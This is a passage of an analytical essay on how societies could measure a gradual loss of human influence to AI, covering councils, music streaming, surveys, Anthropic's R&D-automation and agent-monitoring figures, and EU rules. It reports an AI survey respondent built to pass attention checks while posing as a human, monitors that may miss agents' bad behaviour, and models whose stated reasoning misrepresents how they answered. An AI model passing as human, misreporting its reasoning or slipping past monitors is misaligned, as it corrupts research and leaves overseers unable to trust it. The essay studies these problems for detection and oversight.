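In Wiblin's interview, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud said that Deger Turan, another author of the original paper and the head of Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud considers this very hard, because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something and working out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. He isn't sure that even the share of people with jobs is the right thing to measure.

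A simple formula shows what such an index would need to capture. People's influence over whether a council chooses option A could be written as

I = P(A | most people want A) − P(A | most people oppose A).

Suppose councils approve data centres 90% of the time when most residents want them and 30% of the time when most oppose them. The difference between the two rates, I, is 0.6. If councils approve 90% of them whatever residents think, I is 0. Residents who want a data centre would be equally satisfied in both cases, so a survey of their satisfaction would give the same result. The formula would also mislead if AI persuaded residents to want whatever the council was already going to do, because approvals would match public opinion closely and I would be high.

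Other projects start with what is easier to observe. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and social life. The *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* is a set of forecasts that Metaculus runs with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who have monitored democratic norms since 2017. They chose its 39 indicators, on subjects such as fair elections and civil liberties. Having experts choose the indicators in advance makes it harder for anyone to pick only convenient ones later. But a country could do well on fair elections even if its legislators stopped changing the drafts they were given. Forecasters may also consult AI, so a count of past events is safer than a forecast.

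Combining indicators into one score can also hide missing data. *ai amplified democratic backsliding an exploration* describes an index of countries that leaves out any indicator a country has no data for, so that countries are not penalised for gaps. Suppose a country scores 80, 70, 60 and 20 out of 100 on four indicators, for an average of 57.5. If it stops publishing the figures behind the 20, its average rises to 70. An index of lost influence should therefore report missing data separately, as a warning.

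### What AI makes and what people listen to

Deezer, a music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks each day, and on peak days they make up more than half of its new music. But Wendel (2026) reported for the company in October, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same is true now, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

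AI seems to have taken over half of music when only uploads are counted, but its share of genuine streams is very small. Both figures are useful. A large number of AI uploads can make new musicians harder to find, even if few people play the AI tracks. But influence over culture depends mostly on what people hear and repeat, so a cultural measure needs to count supply and attention separately.

Deezer's figure for attention partly reflects the company's policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. A service that recommended them would probably find that they received a larger share of attention. The figure also leaves out songs that musicians wrote with some help from AI.

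Deezer's count also depends on AI, because the company finds AI tracks with an automated detector. Listeners could not replace the detector, because 97% of people in a blind test with two AI songs and one human song could not tell which was which. But people can check the detector without trusting it. They could run it on recordings from before AI music existed, where every track it flags is a false alarm. They could also run it on new AI tracks they made themselves, where every track it passes is a miss. An outside group should do this, because Deezer sells the detector to other companies.

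Deezer has also compared what people believe with what its records show. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one such track. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have AI music without realising it. However, people who move their playlists may have larger collections, and one track among thousands is easy to miss. A better study would check the playlists of the same people it surveyed.

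### When AI rates its own share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out the company's plans to track the share of its research and development that AI performs, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

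*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and grouped them by type. Claude studied how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise.

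The measured share of work that AI does at Anthropic depends heavily on how much involvement counts. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, led 26% of it, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as AI's share.

Having one copy of Claude rate work that another copy studied is not an independent check, because both could make the same error. Work records contain a lot of Claude's output but may omit the lunch conversation in which a researcher decided what to study, which would make Claude's role look too large. Its role would look too small if Claude tended to credit people for decisions they merely approved. Anthropic could check for such errors by asking the staff who did a few hundred of the tasks, and some outsiders, to rate those tasks without AI.

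The oversight figures have a similar weakness. In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent, or about one in 2,000. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behavior. To tell which, people would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

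Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, but the public may not see what they find. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

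Even with good data, a vague warning threshold can fail because people with good access can disagree about whether a measure has reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

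*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. If companies publish such figures only when it suits them, the figures could be missing for the period when the largest change occurs.

### Surveys that AI might answer

Surveys can show whether people feel they have a say. Most now take place online, where researchers can't see who is answering. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent built from OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. It had an assigned age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed with realistic mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When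 a survey told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

Someone could use AI respondents to push a poll in a chosen direction, but people who used them only to collect the survey fee might also distort the results. One of Westwood's questionnaires measured people's desire for social chaos, and the AI respondent never agreed with two of the statements. Westwood thinks the AI's safety training was probably part of the reason. He could have fixed this with a small change to the prompt, but someone filling in surveys for money might not bother. AI-generated answers could therefore make the public look calmer than it is. However, feeling powerless is different from wanting chaos, and nobody has shown that AI respondents understate feelings of powerlessness.

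In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI that passes quality checks is still a long way from infiltrating real surveys. They distinguish a person who uses a chatbot to help with an answer, a person who hands a survey link to an AI agent, and an agent that joins a survey company's panel and answers surveys on its own. Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent on a panel would also need a believable account history, because companies such as Prolific track identities, devices and patterns of behaviour. Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot check the result directly. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is sound.

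There is still little evidence on how often AI agents answer real surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that could separate verified people from three AI agents, and found that results varied widely across the seven survey platforms they tested. In April, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported on a study that had found no infiltration yet, but quoted a warning that things were changing too fast to predict even a couple of months ahead. By September, *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) still described agents as rare on most platforms, but argued that free, easily installed agents make current rates a poor guide to future ones.

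People who answer with a chatbot's help are probably a bigger problem today. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, although some may have been rearranging their own text.

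Software that looks for AI-written text offers limited protection. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that such software could spot simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining clues about how respondents behaved worked better. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends recording keystrokes and asking people directly whether they used AI. In its experiments, agents often admitted to being AI and refused to continue. Asking would not catch an agent like Westwood's, which was told to pass as a person.

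An invented example shows how much damage contamination could do. Suppose the share of people who feel they have no say rises from 40% to 60% over ten years. Meanwhile, AI-generated answers grow from none of the sample to 20% of it, and only a fifth of those answers report having no say. The survey would then show

(0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 52%.

A rise of 20 points would look like a rise of 12. AI would have to supply half of all answers to hide the rise completely, so moderate contamination would delay a warning without preventing it.

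The most reliable remedy is to choose addresses at random and send interviewers to them. This is slow and expensive, and some people give more polite answers face to face, so switching from online to in-person interviews would make new results hard to compare with earlier ones. Researchers could instead keep the large online survey and interview 1,000 people in person each year as a check. The margin of error would be about three points, small enough to detect the eight-point gap between 52% and 60%.

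Even a perfect survey would measure only what people believe, and people interviewed at home may still repeat what a chatbot told them. Researchers need records to check whether those beliefs are true.

### Coding records by hand

Nobody could read every draft and set of minutes in a country, so researchers will want AI to do most of the reading. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 council decisions and finds that members made a real change to 30% of the drafts. Researchers then read 400 of the decisions, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's answers. They find real changes in only 18%. The AI's figure was higher because it often counted corrected spelling as a real change. In 13% of the 400 decisions, the AI reported a real change where the researchers found none, and in 1% it missed one that they found.

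The researchers can subtract the 12-point difference from the AI's total to get a corrected estimate of 18%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Their own 400 readings alone would also give 18%, with a margin of about 3.8 points. So an AI with this error rate would add very little, despite reading 25 times as many decisions. A more accurate AI would help much more, but researchers can find out how accurate it is only by reading a sample themselves.

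At half an hour per decision, one person would need about five weeks to read 400 decisions. A second person should also read them, to show how often careful people disagree. They would need to repeat this every year, because the AI's errors may change when its developer updates it. If real amendments fell from 18% to 10% while a new version used a looser standard for what counts, the AI's figure could stay at 30%.

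### Finding a baseline from before AI

Kulveit and colleagues note that societies lack outside reference points for judging how well their institutions serve people. A country can compare itself with its own past if the records survive, but not with an identical country that never adopted AI.

Some data series already go back far enough, including labour's share of income and the American National Election Studies, which have asked people since the 1950s whether they have a say in government. For councils, researchers could compare drafts with adopted texts from before ChatGPT's release. But many councils will have thrown away their old drafts, and those that keep good files may also be better run, so the surviving records could make the past look better than it was.

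Some measures have no baseline from before AI. Deezer has run its detector only since the start of 2025, when AI music was already arriving. Companies may never have recorded who actually made a decision, because until recently it had to be a person. In these cases, this year's figure is the best available baseline, so collecting it now is worth more than refining it later. Libraries could keep dated copies on paper or on disks that nobody can alter, though they would have to pay for storage and staff.

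Public influence was limited before AI, too. If members amended 20% of drafts in 2015 and 18% in 2026, AI has probably changed little, even if both figures look low.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he and others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, were training a language model only on text written up to 1930. They planned to ask it how likely various headlines from 1940 were, improve their method until it predicted well, and then use the same method with a current model to forecast the 2030s. This relies on AI, but anyone can check the predictions about 1940 against old newspapers. A method that works for 1940 might not work for the 2030s, though, because no headline from 1940 describes an economy that could run without people.

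### A yearly test with and without AI

Researchers could also test whether AI helps people discover a loss of influence when they are looking for one, or hides it from them. The experiment with residents proposed earlier would instead measure what people pick up in ordinary life.

The researchers would first need cases with known answers. They could ask councils, public agencies and companies to open their private files on 80 recent decisions, including drafts, emails and chat histories. In half of the cases, the files would show that the people formally in charge had changed the outcome, and in the other half that they had approved what AI produced without affecting it. Two researchers would read each file without AI and keep the case only if they agreed. Keeping only clear cases would make the test easier than real life, where many are unclear. Famous cases would be useless because a chatbot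 could look up the answer, as any chatbot with web access now could for how Kingsland wrote its data centre rules.

They would then recruit 100 reporters, clerks and students and randomly choose half of them to use whatever AI they liked. The other half would work without AI, with AI summaries turned off in their search engines. Everyone could read the public documents, request records and phone the people involved, but nobody would see the private files. Each person would spend a day on each of eight decisions and report who had written the proposal, what had changed, and whether the people in charge had influenced the result. Five people from each group would investigate every decision.

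The results might look like these invented ones.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one person misses a case of lost influence | 40% | 25% |
| Cases of lost influence that all five people miss | 0 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Chance that one person raises a false alarm | 20% | 10% |

Individuals clearly do better with AI here, but everyone who used it misses the same six cases. The people without AI make different mistakes, so at least one of them notices each case. The same pattern appears among the ten news outlets that shared a system, and an average score would hide it. If AI made no difference, a gap of six cases to none would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

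The researchers should decide what counts as a warning before they see any results, or they will be tempted to explain a bad one away. A reasonable rule would be to count it as a warning if the group with AI misses at least six more cases of lost influence than the group without it, two years in a row. Each year after the first, new people would investigate 80 decisions, 40 from the first year and 40 new ones.

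The repeated cases would help show whether reporters were losing the habit of working without AI. If they were, the unaided group would get worse, and the gap between the groups could disappear because both were missing the same things. That could be mistaken for an improvement, so a steady rise in what the unaided group misses on the repeated cases should count as a second warning, whatever the gap. The new cases are included because AI systems may learn the answers to the repeated ones. If people with AI improved only on the repeated cases, the likely reason would be that the answers had leaked.

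The test could also favour AI. If people with AI missed fewer cases for several years, and the number of cases that everyone missed did not rise, that would be strong evidence against the premise that AI understates lost influence, at least for people who investigate. It would provide little evidence about the much larger number of people who never ask.

This work would take 800 working days a year, or about three and a half full-time staff, not counting the work on the private files. It would need funding, and institutions would have to open their files. Institutions with more to hide would be less likely to volunteer, so the test would probably understate the problem.

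### Telling delegation from loss

Suppose the test finds that a council has not changed a draft in five years. Its members may have lost control, or they may have found a drafting assistant that understands what they want. Distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence is an open research question, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and most existing measures do not make this distinction. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered, and many would be glad of the help. Similarly, Anthropic's 26% measures how much work Claude leads but not whether the staff could still change the direction of that work.

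People have delegated a decision willingly if they know they have handed it over and could take it back without too much hardship. Kingsland's council members did not know, because nobody had told them that ChatGPT was writing the drafts. The Claude ratings showed that how much control people feel they have is a poor guide to how much they actually have, so it is better to look at what happens when they try to exercise it.

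Elections offer one way to measure this influence. If voters replace a council that welcomed data centres with one that opposes them, the ordinances that AI drafts should change. If AI keeps producing much the same ordinances and the new members keep passing them, the council no longer controls the result. This is a practical way to estimate I in the earlier formula, because the election shows that what people want has changed. Researchers would need to study many towns, since a new council may break its promises for reasons unrelated to AI.

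Another way is to plant mistakes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers examples they should reject and seeing whether they do. If a reviewer catches none of ten planted mistakes, we can be 95% confident that they would catch fewer than about 26% of similar ones. Kingsland ran such a test by accident when ChatGPT referred to a zone that did not exist and the error got through the city's review. In a deliberate test, someone would have to withdraw the faulty drafts before they became law.

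A commenter on the same proposal objected that planted mistakes reveal only the failures that testers expect. An official may notice a mistake and say nothing for fear of being held liable, or report it and get no response for months. Testers should therefore follow each planted mistake until somebody corrects it, not just until a reviewer notices it.

Even willing delegation can turn into a loss of influence without anyone choosing it. A council that has used AI to draft ordinances for a year could still ask its clerk to write the next one. Ten years later, the clerk who knew how may have retired. Councils could measure this loss by having staff draft one ordinance a year without AI and recording how long it takes. If the time rose from three weeks to three months, the council would still have the right to take the work back, but doing so would be much harder. The exercise would delay one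 ordinance a year but give staff some practice.

How much a company would lose by taking work back from AI depends on what its rivals do. A firm might be able to run its accounts department without AI but go bankrupt if its competitors kept using it. Researchers could ask managers whether they could do the work without AI, and whether the firm would survive if it alone did so. If most said they could do the work but the firm would not survive, then most firms would be unable to reverse the decision by themselves, even if they had delegated willingly.

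## What would preserve independent reporting and judgement?

Laws can force institutions to release some files they would otherwise withhold. But reporters also have to find the important facts in them, readers need a way to judge the reports, and people need to learn that others have reached the same conclusion. Most proposals protect only one of these steps.

### Opening the records

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives outside researchers access to data from online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers may collect whatever such a service displays publicly. They can also apply for private data, such as internal documents or the history of what the service recommended to people. The European Commission (2025) requires these applicants to belong to a research institution, to study a "systemic risk" or a company's efforts to reduce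 one, and to publish their results free of charge. National regulators vet the applicants, so companies cannot simply pick friendly researchers.

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under this law. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then ask for data on how often ChatGPT's answers about local government mention who drafted a proposal. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some of ChatGPT's users are among the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function. It is unclear whether the law also covers ordinary chats, in which ChatGPT may answer without searching the web. If it doesn't, researchers might learn how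 ChatGPT reports a council vote but not how it advises someone who asks whether voting is worthwhile.

Researchers have barely begun to get access to private data. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most of the companies concerned have their EU base in Ireland. The law firm Matheson noted around that time that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data and had reportedly rejected one application. Vermeulen and Lemoine have since reported that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

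Public data was hard to get at first too. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. The European Commission has since opened several cases and fined the social network X. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, September 2026) reports on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, who considered the access rules helpful but imperfect.

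According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies fear that researchers will go on "fishing expeditions", while researchers fear that regulators will require data requests so precise that researchers can't find risks they don't yet understand. The second fear matters more for detecting a slow loss of influence. A researcher who requests a thousand AI answers about zoning votes will probably satisfy the regulator, but the evidence may be in answers about school budgets.

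Freedom of information laws open government records to the public. Kingsland's chat history was released under such a law, and *New Scientist* used one in 2025 to obtain some of the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The main weakness of these laws is that officials can avoid leaving a record. A council could require staff to use AI only through accounts that save every session, and to state on each draft which tool wrote it. Taxpayers would pay for the storage and the clerks' time, and staff could still use their own phones. People with AI agents could also send so many requests that governments would have an excuse to restrict the law. Most of these laws don't apply to private companies, even if those companies come to influence many public decisions.

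Evaluators who work inside AI companies could see things that no outsider would think to request. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators there, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It had not become law by 4 December. American regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks in a similar way. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by the finance professor David Beim found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Evaluators at AI companies could become too deferential as well, particularly if they hoped to work there later. They would also need the right to publish their evidence, which METR did not have at Anthropic.

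Employees sometimes reveal what regulators miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 7% for the main financial regulator. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%.

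But whistleblower laws usually protect only certain kinds of disclosure. California's law on advanced AI, signed in 2025, protects safety staff who report a danger of catastrophe, defined as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That provision would not protect an engineer who reported that a company had trained its chatbot to describe governments more kindly. Legislators could extend it to cover deliberate changes in how a chatbot describes public affairs. Even then, a company with few human employees would have few people who could report such changes.

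### Paying for reporting

Somebody has to read the records once they are open. In Britain, the BBC spends up to £8 million a year of households' television licence fees on as many as 165 local democracy reporters. They work for local news organisations, cover councils, and share their stories with other outlets. A reporter who attends the same council for years could notice that its members had stopped changing drafts, which a search engine would not show unless somebody searched for it. The scheme could fail if reporters had so many councils to cover that they relied on AI summaries of the meetings. It also depends on the BBC, and the government decides the BBC's funding settlement.

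Some evidence suggests that local reporting keeps governments in check. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, found that American local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed. On $100 million of debt, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing a reporter. Lenders may charge more because they expect governments to be managed worse without a newspaper monitoring them. Other kinds of decline in towns that lose newspapers could also explain the increase, although the researchers compared these towns with similar places that kept theirs.

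Technology companies could pay for reporting instead. Australia and Canada passed laws to make them bargain with publishers. In 2023 Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay. An AI company could likewise leave a country's newspapers out of its answers. Voluntary deals avoid that risk, but they tend to go to large publishers, and a newspaper that relies on an AI company's money has a reason to criticize that company less.

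Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors, which could include journalism. The money available would grow as AI took over more of the economy, when reporters would be most needed. But this funding would also give newsrooms a financial interest in AI's continued growth.

Rules on how AI services use sources could help reporters get credit and readers. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed that Google attribute publishers' work properly in AI answers and let publishers keep their work out of them. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, because the law lists media pluralism as something to protect. These rules would cost the public little, but links alone won't pay for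 much reporting when so few people click on them.

A better rule might require an AI answer to show how many separate reports it relies on, since ten links may all lead back to one article. If readers saw the note "all of this comes from one reporter who attended the meeting", they could judge how much to trust the answer and would know that they wouldn't have the information without that reporter. AI companies would have to trace each fact to its origin, which is difficult when articles don't credit one another.

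### Labels and claims that people can check

The EU also has rules to help people recognise AI content. Since 2 August 2026, companies that make generative AI systems have had to mark the systems' output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public about matters such as politics or public services must label it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. According to the law firm Cobalt, a July amendment postponed other parts of the AI Act but left these duties in place.

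Text doesn't need the label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the review must examine the substance, not just the spelling, and any significant change by AI after the review cancels the exemption. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. News organisations that sign can claim the exemption through their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

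Most AI-assisted news will therefore probably carry no visible label. The exemption makes sense if the labels are meant to stop unchecked text from misleading people, but it makes them less useful for finding out how much of the public debate AI writes. If a European city manager published an AI-written notice about data centres after reviewing it, as Spell says he reviewed Kingsland's drafts, the city could argue that the notice needed no label. The duties are also too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

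Marchal and colleagues want records that show which people and AI systems changed a document, not only whether AI was involved. Each person or system that made a change would add a digital signature, a code that anyone can check and that no longer matches if someone later alters the text. AI agents would also carry credentials stating who owns them and which model they run on. In Kingsland, such a record could have shown council members that ChatGPT wrote the first draft and which lines their city manager changed.

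Parts of this system exist. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where content came from, and its partnerships with OpenAI, NVIDIA and others on SynthID, an invisible watermark. These records work only if most companies take part, and Marchal and colleagues list other problems. Governments could use them to track authors, and politicians could dismiss a genuine video because it lacked a signature. A signature also can't show that a document is true, or that a summary includes the most important information.

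The second proposal is that AI systems should make claims in a form that people could prove wrong. If an assistant told a resident that the council still makes its own decisions, it would have to list the votes it examined, the sources it rejected and the weight it gave to conflicting evidence. It would also state what would change its conclusion, such as finding that members had amended fewer than one draft in ten. The resident could then check how many drafts members had amended.

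This would require some extra computing time from AI companies and some patience from users. It could also backfire. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which models' accounts of their reasoning did not match how they had reached an answer, and other research in which people trusted a system more just because it gave an explanation. Nobody has tested the full proposal. The statement of what would change the model's answer is probably the most useful part, because a resident can check it against the minutes even if the rest of the explanation is invented.

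They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and museums would maintain them. A group of libraries could, for instance, keep verified minutes and drafts from 500 councils from before ChatGPT, so that later researchers could compare them with newer ones. Public money would probably have to pay for the staff. Whoever chose the contents would have great influence over what later generations accepted as true, so several institutions in different countries should hold copies and publish their reasons for any change. The collections would also need new material each year so that they didn't describe only the past.

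### Keeping the skills in use

A trustworthy archive is of little use if nobody can interpret it without AI. Aviation has faced a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position or noticing that an instrument had failed. If journalism is similar, reporters might still write well after years of using AI but become worse at noticing when a summary leaves something out.

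*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) collects proposals from technology experts, including "human-only zones" of work where employers prohibit AI. A newspaper could have each reporter cover one council meeting a month from the original documents, without AI. This would take more time, and a struggling newspaper would be tempted to drop the practice first. Editors could also formally comply with the rule while reporters quietly used chatbots.

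The report collects the opinions of 386 experts, who were not a random sample, and does not test whether such zones work. It also shows how hard it is to keep AI out, even among people worried about depending on it. Anderson and Rainie used language models to help identify themes in the answers, and 26% of the essay writers who answered a question about AI use said they had used it to some extent.

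### Comparing experience in person

Even if a good report reaches everyone, people may not act unless they know that others have drawn the same conclusion. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot so that they roughly resemble the population. The members meet over several weekends, question experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations.

Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change the following year. Polls had already shown support for reform, so the assembly may have done more to persuade politicians to hold a vote than to change public opinion. France's assembly on climate change had less influence. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

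Both assemblies dealt with issues that everyone knew about. An assembly designed to detect a loss of influence could ask 100 people from 20 towns to describe the last time they tried to change an official decision, and to bring the paperwork. If people from town after town had received the same polite refusal, they would notice the pattern without an AI system. Choosing members by lot would also keep the assembly from hearing mainly from people who had failed to change a decision. Researchers would still need to check the members' stories against records, since even 100 typical people can share a mistaken belief.

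Governments usually pay for assemblies, so they can choose a harmless topic or a biased set of experts. Belgium's German-speaking region reduced this risk in 2019 by creating a permanent council of citizens that picks the topics. Assemblies could also bring AI back in at the end to draft their conclusions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred AI-written group statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Marchal and colleagues see promise in such tools but note a concern that AI mediators could silence minority views, which in an assembly about lost influence might be those of the one former clerk who knew how the drafts were written.

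### When the government pays

Public money could give a government control over the reporters who are supposed to watch it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of problem as shifting the burden, where people use one institution to control another and end up more dependent on the first. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a generous income. People would be safer from the companies but would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Similarly, a state that protected people from harmful AI-made culture would gain great power over how they understood the world.

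Governments can use funding to put pressure on the media. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government used state advertising to reward friendly media. In 2025 the US Congress withdrew $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting, after President Trump accused the broadcasters of bias. But *Funding Democracy* (Neff and Pickard, 2021) compared 33 countries and found that those with well-funded, independent public media tended to have healthier democracies. This shows that public funding and a free press can coexist, though not that the funding helped, since healthy democracies may simply be more willing to pay for good public media.

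A government would have less control over the reporting it funds if it couldn't choose who received the money. It could give each adult a £10 voucher each year to spend on any news organisation that employs reporters. With about 55 million adults, Britain would spend £550 million a year, nearly 70 times the budget for local democracy reporters. Ministers couldn't punish one newspaper without cutting everyone's voucher. But people might spend their vouchers on outlets that entertained or reassured them, and few would think of paying for a reporter to attend planning committees. A smaller fund for council reporting, with its budget fixed for ten years, would fill that gap better.

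Several independent funders would also be safer than one, because a newsroom supported by subscribers, a charity and a public fund could survive losing any one of them. This protection would weaken if AI came to produce most of a country's income. The charity's endowment, the government's taxes and the subscribers' benefits would then all come from AI companies' profits, so all three funders would have the same reason to avoid upsetting those companies. Countries would do better to build endowments for reporting while their income still comes from many sources.

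### Whether people could keep up

Another objection is that people working without AI would be too slow to understand an economy that AI ran. They probably would be, if they had to follow every decision. But people can check some results without repeating the work that produced them. Several American states count votes by machine and then have people inspect a random sample of the paper ballots. In a two-candidate race where the reported result is correct, one common method needs an average of about

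2 ln(1/α) / m²

ballots, where m is the winner's lead as a share of the votes and α is the highest acceptable risk of approving a wrong result. With a 10-point lead and a 5% risk, that is about 600 ballots, whether a hundred thousand people voted or ten million. The people checking don't need to understand the machine's software.

People who check elections need paper ballots that a person can read, and an economy run by AI might have no equivalent. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring AI systems or their output to be understandable enough for people to navigate law, science and public institutions unaided. Companies would resist this if simpler systems performed worse. Without such a rule, people could still check whether policy changed after an election, but if it hadn't, they might be unable to explain why and might need AI advisers to plan a remedy.

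Slowness is less of a problem for detection. A two-month check would be too slow to stop a bad financial trade, but quick enough to find a trend that develops over ten years. It would be too slow to catch a sudden coup at the end of that trend, which is a reason to start checking early.

### A small check or broad limits?

A society could instead limit AI's influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues consider laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, keep AI out of certain fields or restrict its ownership of assets. Such laws could slow the loss of influence, while an independent check can only reveal it. But they also rule out some of AI's benefits, and the more they rule out, the more companies gain by evading them. A country that adopted them while others did not might also fall behind, and the most powerful economies would then be in places where people had the least say.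 Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

For detection alone, adding a few independent teams can work about as well as a ban. In the earlier example, a shared AI system doubles ten news outlets' chances of spotting a trend but has a 20% chance of hiding it from all of them. The alternative to a ban is to add three well-funded teams that work without AI and independently of one another, each with a 50% chance of spotting the trend. The numbers are invented.

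| Arrangement | Chance that everyone misses the trend |
|---|---|
| All ten outlets share the AI system | 20% |
| No outlet may use AI | 2.8% |
| Ten outlets share the AI system, and three teams work without it | 2.5% |
| The same, but each team has only a 20% chance | 10% |

The three teams, with ten reporters each, would cost about £1.5 million a year at the BBC scheme's rate, and the other outlets could keep their AI. The last row shows what would happen if the teams lost their skills or couldn't follow an economy run by AI. In that case, the teams would still halve the risk, but they would be a much worse substitute for a ban.

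The calculation counts a trend as noticed if one team finds it. The public would still have to hear about it and believe it, which would be harder if most people read the teams' work through AI summaries, so the teams should be able to publish directly, in print or on the air. They should also have a legal right to the records they need.

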